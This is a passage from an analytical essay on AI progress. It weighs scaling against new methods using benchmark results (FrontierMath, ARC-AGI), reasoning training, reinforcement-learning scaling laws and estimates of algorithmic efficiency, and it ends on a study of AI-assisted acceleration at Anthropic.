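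Marcus also wrote that deep learning on its own struggled even with arithmetic, which is hard to reconcile with the later results in mathematics. The phrase "on its own" makes his claim easier to defend, since many models can now use symbolic tools. His other example was the 2021 NetHack Challenge, a contest in a dungeon game that generates a new map every time. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries 3 to 1. This was a real defeat for the methods of the day, but the contest involved no language model scaled up on text, and Marcus was citing a past result rather than making a forecast.

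Marcus later described the essay more narrowly, telling Communications of the ACM that it was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. The essay does discuss AGI, but it also suggested that diminishing returns might be near, and a reader in 2022 could reasonably have taken it as a warning that language models were about to stall. Read that way, it was wrong. Its claim that scaling alone would not reach AGI is still unresolved, and may remain so for as long as people disagree about what AGI is and what counts as scaling alone.

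### From 5 percent to 97.6

The late-2024 reports also brought forecasts of a slowdown. In Bloomberg's story, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said that models would keep improving but that the earlier pace "just wasn't sustainable". Ravid Shwartz-Ziv of New York University told the Wall Street Journal in May 2025 that progress was quite small at all the labs.

When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the model then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

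The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI (2026) says in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that its revision addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty problems could have lowered the early scores, but they can't account for much of the gain. If 42 percent of the original 50 had been faulty, 29 would have been sound, and a model that solved two or three of those would have scored at most about 10 percent on them.

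Anyone who expected AI progress in mathematics to stall in 2025 was badly wrong. But mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well, so fourteen months of progress on such problems doesn't show that models improved as fast at work whose results are harder to check.

Professional forecasters and AI researchers have also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts alongside "superforecasters", who have strong records in forecasting tournaments. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert on the panel is substantially underestimating progress. Half of the panel gave forecasts above the median, so some may have been about right.

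This is better evidence than any single pundit's mistake because the institute collected the forecasts before the results were in, but it is evidence only about benchmarks. In the institute's June 2026 report, the median expert expects AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. To count as AGI, a system must beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Experts who underestimate test scores may also be predicting AGI too late, but they could equally be right that it takes a long time to turn high scores into useful work.

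### Why passing a test does not vindicate spending

The FrontierMath result shows that the field got past a hard test, but not that more resources were the reason. Showing that would have required using the best recipe of July 2025, unchanged, with the resources of September 2026.

Training recipes changed a great deal in between. If Meta's figure is right, one rebuild of its recipe had the same effect as using more than ten times the compute. Mathematics scores depend especially strongly on method. In GPT-4.5's table, the model with the most pre-training scored less than half as much on AIME as a small model with reasoning training. Zhang and colleagues also found that mathematics scores rose steeply at a fixed model size.

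How much this damages the claim depends on the version. Amodei and Aschenbrenner included a steady supply of better methods in their forecasts, so they should have expected a rapid rise in mathematics scores, and it counts in their favour. The rise doesn't support the strong version, which holds that the older recipe would have reached the same scores with more resources, because nobody has tried it.

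The result is just as unhelpful to critics who say that new ideas are required, unless they named those ideas beforehand. If every improvement counts as a new idea once it has worked, no result could count against their claim.

### Failures that nobody publishes

The public record of large training runs leaves out many of the bad ones. The public knows about Behemoth and Claude 3.5 Opus mainly because people talked to journalists, and a company that abandons a model has no reason to announce it. Suppose companies make 20 forecasts for large runs, and 15 come true. If they publish all 15 successes and only one of the five failures, outsiders see a success rate of 94 percent instead of 75.

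News reports are selective in the other direction. A model that performs as planned isn't news, and the insiders who contact a reporter may well be the unhappy ones. Commentators also choose which old predictions to cite. Marcus's title became famous because progress continued after it, while few people recall the forecasts of slow progress that were about right. Benchmarks get attention when models go from failing to passing them, which makes such benchmarks seem more typical than they are.

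Vague predictions are more misleading than missing ones because readers can mistake them for a track record. OpenAI's promise of novel capabilities with every order-of-magnitude increase in scale can't be proved wrong unless someone specifies the capabilities, and there is no agreed result that would show deep learning had hit a wall.

### What forecasts on record would show

These cases don't show which of the possible explanations is right. Developers could find out by registering forecasts of both loss and test scores before a run, then keeping the recipe and data fixed. Each combination of correct and incorrect forecasts would point to a different cause.

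| Loss | Test scores | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | As forecast | The trend held, and any disappointment was about price or hype |
| As forecast | Too low | Lower loss no longer brings the expected abilities |
| Too high, until the developer fixes a fault | Too low | Bad execution |
| Too high, with no fault and enough fresh data | Too low | The scaling law has stopped working |
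| As forecast | Too high | The tests were easier than expected, or post-training did more |

If Chen is right, GPT-4.5 belongs in the first row. Behemoth probably belongs in the third, although it would not have qualified for the test because its recipe changed halfway through the run. The 2024 slowdown reports can't be placed in any row because they contain no loss figures or numerical forecasts.

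Critics would have to register forecasts too. Marcus could name a task that he thinks no language model will do by a certain date, however much its developer spends, and specify which additions would make the model a hybrid. To test whether progress needs only more resources, a laboratory would need to retrain an old recipe with far more compute, train a new recipe with the same amount, and register in advance how large a gap it expects between them. It would be much easier for OpenAI to publish the projected and actual loss for GPT-4.5, since it says it made the projection before the result, and keeping the model's details secret no longer has much commercial value.

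## Reasoning training and test-time compute as a test of the views

GPT-4.5 did worse than a much smaller model at contest mathematics because OpenAI had trained the smaller one to reason before answering. This is the largest change in training method since the first scaling laws, and both sides cite it as support for their view. Critics of scaling see it as the kind of new idea they had been asking for, while advocates see it as a simple method that gave companies two more uses for compute: reinforcement learning and letting a model take longer over each answer.

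### How a model learns to reason

In reasoning training, a developer gives a pre-trained model problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, writing out its reasoning each time. The program marks the final answers, and training makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) had their models attempt each problem 16 times. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average score is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training adjusts the model by an amount that depends on these differences. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

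The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. A small model from 2019 that never solved a contest problem would have had no good attempts to learn from, so reasoning training may have become possible only after pre-training had produced models that could solve some of these problems.

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned through reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change its approach when one wasn't working. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar model, R1, four months later. An experimental forerunner, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the company fixed this by collecting thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then alternating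 reinforcement learning with ordinary training on good answers.

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75 percent of its pre-training compute. OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1.

### Spending more on each answer

A developer can use test-time compute by having the model write a longer chain of reasoning, or by having it answer many times and choosing among the answers. The simplest way to choose is to take the most common answer. If a model gets the right answer in 30 percent of its attempts and scatters the rest over many wrong answers, the right one usually wins. But if it gives one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, adding more attempts makes that wrong answer more likely to win.

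OpenAI published results on the AIME mathematics contest for o1 and its older chat model, GPT-4o. With one attempt per problem, GPT-4o solved 9.3 percent and o1 solved 74.4 percent. Voting among 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score to only 13.4 percent, but raised o1's to 83.3 percent. Using a learned scoring function to choose from 1,000 attempts raised o1's score to 93 percent. On a set of hard science questions, however, voting improved o1's score by less than one percentage point.

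Extra attempts help most when there is a way to recognise a correct one. In a programming contest that allowed 50 submissions per problem, a version of o1 scored 213 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal, because it could keep submitting until one worked.

The GPT-4o result is some evidence against the strong version of the claim, since sixty-four times the test-time compute raised the score of a model trained the old way by about four points. But voting is a crude way to use compute, and nobody gave GPT-4o a much larger pre-training budget at the same time.

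### Five percent in four years, then 87.5

The ARC-AGI benchmarks provide the best-known evidence for a break with the old trend. In the first version, the test-taker sees a few examples of a puzzle on a coloured grid, works out the rule and applies it. GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020. GPT-4, with roughly a hundred times the pre-training compute, scored near zero, and GPT-4o reached 5 percent in 2024. In December 2024, a preview of o3 scored as follows on 100 unpublished puzzles.

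| | Fewer attempts | More attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

These figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), with costs estimated later from the price of a similar model. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmarks, had paid people about $5 per puzzle. The cheaper run already beat GPT-4o by 70 points, and the much more expensive run added another 12. Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens in both runs, so nearly all the extra money went on more attempts rather than longer ones.

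ARC Prize concluded that "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results" and that further progress was about new ideas. The long flat stretch in earlier models' scores supports this, but nobody tested it by giving GPT-4 more compute. ARC Prize also speculated that o3 works by searching through possible chains of reasoning, guided by a model that judges them.

The jump is harder to interpret than it looks. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training. OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released was a different version. Very different methods had also done well on the benchmark. Simple brute-force enumeration had reached up to 50 percent years earlier, and a large ensemble of low-compute entries to a public competition could score 81 percent on another hidden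 set. The flat scores of earlier language models therefore showed only how one kind of system did on one kind of puzzle. The jump still matters for forecasting, because anyone who had extrapolated from GPT-3 and GPT-4o would have missed it.

### The same model with a better memory

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The score compares the number of moves a model needs with the number people need. A model plays through a harness, the software that passes it each frame of the game and carries out its moves.

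In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and its predecessor GPT-5.5 only 0.4 percent. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes much of the problem to the harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with a sixth of the output tokens.

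ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra in September with both its standard harness and a "Provider Adapter" that uses OpenAI's memory features. It published scores and total costs for several levels of reasoning effort in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost in thousands of dollars, standard harness | Cost in thousands of dollars, Provider Adapter |
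|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort on the adapter than at maximum effort on the standard harness. Test-time compute made a large difference when the model kept losing track of its earlier reasoning, but very little otherwise. More reasoning also usually made the whole run cheaper, presumably because the model wasted fewer moves.

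The gain from the harness needed no further training and lowered the cost, so it can't count as a return to scale. It wasn't much of a breakthrough either, since OpenAI already used both features in its products. Aschenbrenner's word "unhobbling" fits it well, because the standard harness left out a kind of memory that the model had learned to rely on and that human players always have.

A fair measure of progress between models has to keep the harness fixed. On the standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8 percent for Sol to 62.7 percent for Astra. The widely repeated comparison of 7.8 percent with 99.9 percent mixes the two harnesses, so it overstates how much the model improved.

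Astra's notes during the games are also relevant to the argument over world models and symbols. Astra wrote the games down as logical rules in its own compact shorthand, and tracked objects, positions and unfinished plans. LeCun and Marcus had doubted that language models would acquire such structure without a different design. On the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96 percent of levels. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

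OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of research and major investment in pre-training and reinforcement learning. This account fits all three positions on AI progress.

### Why GPT-5 took less training compute

According to Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the usual hundredfold increase per generation. But OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5, which many people had found disappointing for its price.

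Epoch AI attributes this to the returns to reasoning training. Developers had typically spent a hundred times as much on pre-training as on post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let them cut pre-training spending about tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, a model that had cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could now be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The estimate rests on limited data and varies by benchmark.

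OpenAI could have combined both approaches by applying the same techniques to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, the compute for experiments and enough good training tasks, and a larger model needs more of all three. The better method also saved money on compute only in GPT-5's final training run, while OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

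Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. Post-training compute was growing perhaps tenfold every four months. At that rate it would soon make up most of the training budget, and tripling it would then nearly triple the total. Epoch therefore forecast that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's talk of major investment in Astra fits the forecast but doesn't confirm it.

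### A curve with a ceiling

If reinforcement learning has reliable scaling laws of its own, then developers who have the idea can go back to treating progress as a matter of spending. Khatri and colleagues made the first large attempt to find one, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that learned to solve mathematics problems. They fitted the share of problems solved, R, with

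R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that brings half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Take a model that starts at 20 percent with a ceiling of 60, and let B be 1. It reaches 40 percent at C_mid, 56.4 percent at ten times that compute and 59.6 percent at a hundred times. Close to the ceiling, the remaining gap shrinks as a power of compute, so A has much the same role as the irreducible loss in the Chinchilla formula.

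The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half, and three repeated shorter runs gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other. This is encouraging, but doubling the compute is a short extrapolation compared with the factor of 300 in Marin's loss forecast. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, and the model trained on that collection many times. The ceiling applies to one model and one set of problems, and a developer who finds harder or more varied problems may raise it.

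The ceiling also depended on method. Computing the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one recipe. If the fit is right, a company that kept the less precise arithmetic could not have passed 0.52 by buying more chips. Some methods that looked better at small budgets had lower ceilings. Yet most of the changes Khatri and colleagues tried mainly affected how fast a model approached its ceiling, and their best recipe, ScaleRL, combined techniques that others had already published, so it didn't require a deep discovery.

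### Ord's exchange rate

Toby Ord's objection is again about how much compute the gains require. His late 2025 essay *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Accuracy on the AIME rises with the logarithm of compute in both, but only half as steeply for reinforcement learning as for test-time compute. Raising a score from 20 to 80 percent takes about a hundredfold increase in test-time compute, or a ten-thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 shows a similar trend for reinforcement learning, with a rise from 26 to 88 percent over four orders of magnitude.

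Such increases were affordable only because reinforcement learning started with so little compute. Raising it from 1 to 10 percent of pre-training compute increases the total training cost by 9 percent. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning after GPT-5, after which gains would no longer be cheap. Companies would then have to rely on longer answers, which cost money every time someone uses the model. In the forum version of his essay, Ord added that this lengthens AI timelines.

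He also estimates that matching a full GPT generation, a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute, would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. This estimate rests on much weaker evidence, because it combines the slopes from OpenAI's charts with older estimates of how test-time compute trades against training, one of which comes from board games. By his figures, tripling pre-training helps as much as a 27-fold increase in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thought that tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pre-training. These claims can't both be true for the same task at the same budget. The disagreement probably comes partly from the choice of task, since reasoning training helps far more with contest mathematics than with remembering facts.

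Ord and Epoch AI do agree that reinforcement learning stops giving large gains for little added compute once it makes up a large part of training compute. Astra's results don't refute Ord, because he allowed for another jump or two, and a new model may reflect better methods as well as more compute. A slope measured on o1 and o3 reflects the training methods of 2024 and 2025 and may not hold for later ones.

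### Newer laws, and a dispute about what training adds

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the shape of the curve can be predicted. They fitted two laws to the first 200 steps of training a 14-billion-parameter model. One had a ceiling, as in ScaleRL. In the other, the score rose by a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in compute, without limit. Both fitted almost perfectly. When the team nearly doubled the compute, a model trained on mathematics alone followed the law without a ceiling more closely, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Forecasts for mathematics held up well, but those for coding and planning were erratic.

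Longer extrapolations have worked outside language models. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that Elo, a chess-style rating, rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute, and that the trend could be extrapolated up to a hundredfold. No comparable result exists yet for reasoning models on tasks unlike their training problems.

Cheng and colleagues also examined whether reinforcement learning gives a model new ways to reason or only makes it use its existing ones more often. This matters for the strong version of the claim because, if the older model could already find the solutions given enough attempts, reasoning training made it less expensive to use an ability that the old recipe had already produced.

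The usual test counts how many problems a model solves at least once in N attempts. Suppose that before training, a model solves each of two problems 1 percent of the time. It will probably fail both on a single attempt but will almost certainly solve both within 1,024. If training raises the success rate on one problem to 90 percent and drops the other to zero, the average for a single attempt rises from 1 to 45 percent, but the trained model can solve only one of the two problems, however many attempts it gets. Cheng and colleagues saw this pattern often, especially in mathematics. On a planning task called BoxNet, however, training raised success within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 percent.

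They also found that 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers took a route that didn't appear in 16 answers from the older model. This is weak evidence of new reasoning, because a route that the older model takes in 1 percent of its attempts has an 85 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 16.

So the strong version is partly right for some problems, but only where someone can tell which of a thousand attempts is correct. Paying to run the older model many times may be a real substitute for a newer one when the task is a proof that a program can check, but not when it is a business plan, which has no comparable test.

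### A new idea, or a simple one that scaled

Those who say that a new idea was necessary can point out that four years of larger pre-training runs had barely raised scores on ARC-AGI-1 before o3 arrived. A forecaster who had only the curve for predicting web text could not have foreseen o3's gains or when they would come.

Those who favour scale can answer that the idea was simple and spread fast. DeepSeek described its own version within four months of o1, and ScaleRL needed no new technique. Scores then rose fairly steadily with compute. Pre-training had also prepared models for reasoning training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained small models with pre-training budgets that varied by a factor of a thousand. After the models had learned from examples of reasoning, but before any reinforcement learning, those with more pre-training were consistently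 better at puzzles.

The four months it took to copy the idea do not show how long it took to develop, though. ARC Prize recalls that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, hinted in June 2023 that his company was researching this kind of search. Well-funded laboratories therefore had the general idea at least fifteen months before o1 and needed that time to make it work.

On balance, the episode counts against the view that the recipe of 2020 to 2023 would be enough at an affordable price. It counts about as heavily against the view that language models needed replacing, because the new method works on top of a pre-trained transformer. It is consistent with the forecasts of people like Amodei, who assumed a steady supply of improvements, and with the view that progress comes from resources and ideas together.

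A fairly cheap experiment could better separate the contribution of reasoning training from that of scale. Researchers would take models from one family at several levels of pre-training, spanning at least a hundredfold range, and give each the same reasoning training, with no benchmark puzzles in it. They would also test versions without reasoning training, using equal test-time compute. If reasoning training helped the models with the least pre-training as much as those with the most, then only the idea had been missing, and people could have used it years earlier. If it did almost nothing until pre-training passed some level, the idea was of little use without scale. If the models without reasoning training caught up when given enough attempts and a way to choose among them, reasoning training mainly saved compute.

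The other useful evidence would come from an obstacle that critics name now, such as learning a job over several months. Advocates could forecast how far the present method will get on it with ten and a hundred times the current reinforcement learning compute. If developers overcame the obstacle as forecast without changing the method, that would favour the view that progress needs only more resources. If scores stayed flat until somebody changed the method, as they did on ARC-AGI-1, that would favour the view that progress also needs new ideas, and the delay would show how quickly the field can find one.

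## How much past progress came from compute and how much from better methods

Reasoning training was one of many changes in method, and their combined contribution to past progress matters for forecasting. If compute produced most of the past decade's progress, AI progress should slow when spending does, but if better methods produced most of it, progress could continue on chips that companies already own. Researchers have estimated both contributions, but their estimates depend on the size of the models they compare, and AI companies keep the best evidence about recent progress confidential.

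### Equal performance for less compute

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute an old and a new training method need to reach the same performance, as Hernandez and Brown did with image classifiers. Retraining a decade of language models would be much harder, so Ho and colleagues used published results. They collected more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard text datasets, Wikitext and Penn Treebank, and fitted a scaling law that also included the year. Larger models and more text explain part of the improvement over time, and they attributed the rest to better methods.

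Economists measure technological progress in much the same way. They work out how much growth extra labour and capital can explain, and call the remainder (the Solow residual) productivity. For AI, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains, the usual model is

C = A × T

where C is capability, T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Nobody observes A directly, so researchers calculate it as C divided by T. It therefore absorbs anything else that affected the results, including mistakes in the compute figures.

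Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 14 months. Over a decade, even a small difference in halving time compounds into a very large difference in the compute needed.

| Halving time | Efficiency gain per year | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 17 million times |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 33,000 times |
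| 14 months | 1.8 times | 380 times |

They concluded that growing compute had contributed even more than better algorithms. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, their data imply that compute grew by seven orders of magnitude in ten years, while algorithmic efficiency grew by more than four. Compute's share, counted in orders of magnitude, is a little over 60 percent. It would be 73 percent with the longest halving time in the table and 49 percent with the shortest.

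Progress in some other areas of computing has also been split fairly evenly between hardware and algorithms. A 2013 review by Grace, cited by Hernandez and Brown, covered chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem solving. In many of these areas, better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. Grace considered the estimates optimistic, partly because people notice problems that are progressing quickly and find it easier to measure progress on them. The same caution applies to language modelling.

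### Catching up and moving the frontier

More recent figures are mostly higher than 2.8 times a year. Amodei guessed that better algorithms were cutting the cost of a given capability about fourfold a year, and Altman put the yearly fall in price at tenfold. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) mentions rumours of tenfold efficiency gains a year. Progress may have sped up, but the figures also measure different things. For example, Ho and colleagues covered only pre-training, while Altman's prices also reflect cheaper chips and lower profit margins.

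The most important distinction is between catch-up progress and frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reproduce something a model can already do. Frontier progress is how much new methods improve the best model anyone can build.

Suppose the first model to reach a certain score took 10^25 FLOP to train, and a year later a smaller company reached the same score with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 33-fold reduction. But if the smaller company distilled the first model, its result depended on the larger run, and the first company had no such model to learn from.

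Followers also know that the goal is achievable and roughly how well a model has to do, so they can choose data to suit that goal and stop when they reach it. The first company may also have been inefficient because it was in a hurry. Gopher's developers trained it on far too little text for its size, so part of the saving available to later developers came from avoiding that mistake.

Catch-up progress can understate how much the same methods help the largest models, because developers who are catching up usually train with less compute, and some methods help less at that scale. Distillation and well-chosen data, however, tend to make catch-up progress look faster.

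Using the wrong rate of improvement in methods can badly distort a forecast. If training compute grows fourfold a year and frontier methods improve threefold a year, effective compute grows about 21,000-fold in four years. Using a tenfold catch-up rate instead would give a forecast of about 2.6 million-fold, more than 120 times as much.

### Gains that grow with the model

Even frontier progress has no single rate if a method's benefit depends on the size of the training run. The model C = A × T relies on the assumption that the benefit is the same at every size. If that were right, researchers could reproduce the past decade's gains in small experiments by adding the main inventions to an old training recipe and measuring how much compute they saved.

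*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments of this kind. The total gain they found at 10^15 FLOP was 7.9 times, far below the earlier estimate of 22,000 times. Improvements that help equally at every scale account for a minor share of the estimated progress. Two changes explain most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. The larger was the move from LSTMs to transformers, which saves more compute as models grow, and the other was the DeepMind team's rebalancing of model size and training text.

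Rebalancing model size and training data would matter more at larger scales because, under Kaplan and colleagues' rule, most extra compute went into model size, so each increase in compute made the model larger relative to its training data.

A formula with invented numbers shows what a scale-dependent gain does to the accounts. Suppose that the new method's advantage over the old one is

gain = 8 × (C/10^15)^0.3

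where C is now the compute used to train the new model. The gain is 8 times at 10^15 FLOP, 127 times at 10^19 and about 2,000 times at 10^23. Now suppose that the field moves from the old method at 10^15 FLOP to the new method at 10^23. To get the same result, the old method would have needed 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so effective compute has grown 200 billion-fold. The credit for that growth depends on which change the researcher counts first.

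| Order of counting | Credit to the new method | Credit to compute |
|---|---|---|
| New method first, then more compute | 8 times (8%) | 25 billion times (92%) |
| More compute first, then the new method | 2,000 times (29%) | 100 million times (71%) |

Both rows describe the same two models, and the percentages are again shares of the gain measured in orders of magnitude. The data give no reason to prefer counting either the method or the compute first, because part of the gain appears only when the two are combined, as with the complementary inputs in the production function.

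Measured algorithmic progress also depends on which older model is used as the reference. If compute grows fourfold a year, the new method's advantage in this example grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, even if nobody invents anything. A researcher who compares each year's best model with an LSTM would record this growth as algorithmic progress, while one who compares it with an earlier transformer would record none. The paper concludes from this dependence on scale that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than it has helped small ones.

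*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says these results show "conclusively" that the model C = A × T is wrong. Its extreme alternative sets capability equal to the smaller of A and T. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 10. Raising T to 100 raises capability to 100, and the usual calculation attributes the whole gain to compute, although the extra compute would have added nothing if A had been only 10.

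That verdict is fair for the formula, but the size of the transformer's advantage at the frontier is less certain. Hardly anyone would pay to train an LSTM as large as today's models, so researchers extrapolate from smaller ones. Such comparisons can be fragile, as Lourie and colleagues found with their two transformer designs.

If the transformer's advantage did grow with scale, as the finding suggests, Ord was wrong to assume that better algorithms leave the scaling law's exponent unchanged. The finding also makes the strong version of the claim harder to defend. In the invented example, an LSTM would need 8 × 10^28 FLOP to match a transformer trained with 10^25, so anyone who argues that the transformer only saved money has to explain where 8,000 times as much compute would have come from.

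### How often a company measures

Davidson examines what scale-dependent methods imply for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that progress runs away without more chips. Many models of such an explosion depend on one number:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, improvements lead to further improvements fast enough for progress to accelerate, while below 1, diminishing returns eventually stop the acceleration. During an explosion, compute would hardly grow, so researchers could use a new method only at about the scale at which they found it. Past estimates of r are therefore too high, because they include benefits that appeared only later, as training runs got bigger.

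Davidson thinks the error is probably small, because it depends on how much compute grows between the discovery of a method and the measurement of its benefit. He illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture-of-experts, the design Meta used for Behemoth. In his example, the design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25 FLOP. If the benefit rises smoothly between those points, it grows by about 30 percent for every tenfold increase in compute.

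A researcher who measured a new method's benefit after compute had grown a thousandfold would overstate its initial benefit by a factor of 2.2, and one who measured after a threefold increase would overstate it by 13 percent. If compute triples in a year, a company that measured after three months would overstate it by only 3 percent. Davidson guesses that companies do measure every few months. If so, each new method soon becomes part of the reference recipe, and nobody credits it again when larger training runs increase its benefit.

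In another example, he compares two ways of measuring a year's progress in methods. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would need 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. The company could also use the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the efficiency gain at constant compute is a factor of 2.5.

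Even this difference could matter if r is close to 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that research effort has tripled each year. With that rate and Davidson's invented gains, the first calculation gives an r of 1.10 and the second 0.83, so only the first predicts an explosion. Measuring more often would shrink the gap, but a forecaster still needs to know how companies calculate their figures, and Davidson is only guessing about that.

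His reassurance also doesn't extend to estimates that cover a decade, such as that of Ho and colleagues. Researchers could build a long-run figure by multiplying many short-run ones, each measured at the scale of its time. In the transformer example, that would credit the new method with a gain of 8 if people adopted it at 10^15 FLOP, and credit compute with all later gains. This gives a definite answer for the order in which things happened, but the small credit given to the transformer wouldn't prove that the field could have done nearly as well with LSTMs.

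### Anthropic's doubled pace

METR's study of Anthropic is the most direct evidence about recent progress. METR staff worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but say the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

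Part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model gave a figure of 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these unreleased models, whose training runs finished between July and October.

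METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 percent of the present speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research, though this estimate is very uncertain. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and does little research entirely on its own. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't account for how long it has lasted. The timing also fits AI use as the main cause, since the speed-up began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours.

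These findings explain only the acceleration, which is one part of Anthropic's progress. If the pace doubled and AI assistance supplied 80 percent of the increase, then AI assistance accounts for 40 percent of current progress. The same calculation gives 18 percent if the pace rose by a factor of 1.3, and 53 percent if it tripled. The remainder includes everything that was already driving progress before October 2025.

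One of those drivers was growth in compute, which continued. METR found only that this growth did not speed up. The study therefore doesn't show that Anthropic could have kept its earlier pace, let alone doubled it, with only the compute it had in 2025. Steady growth in compute may even have contributed to the acceleration if the newest methods benefit more from scale. AI assistants also run on chips, so some of what METR attributes to AI assistance should be attributed to spending.

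### How firm the finding is

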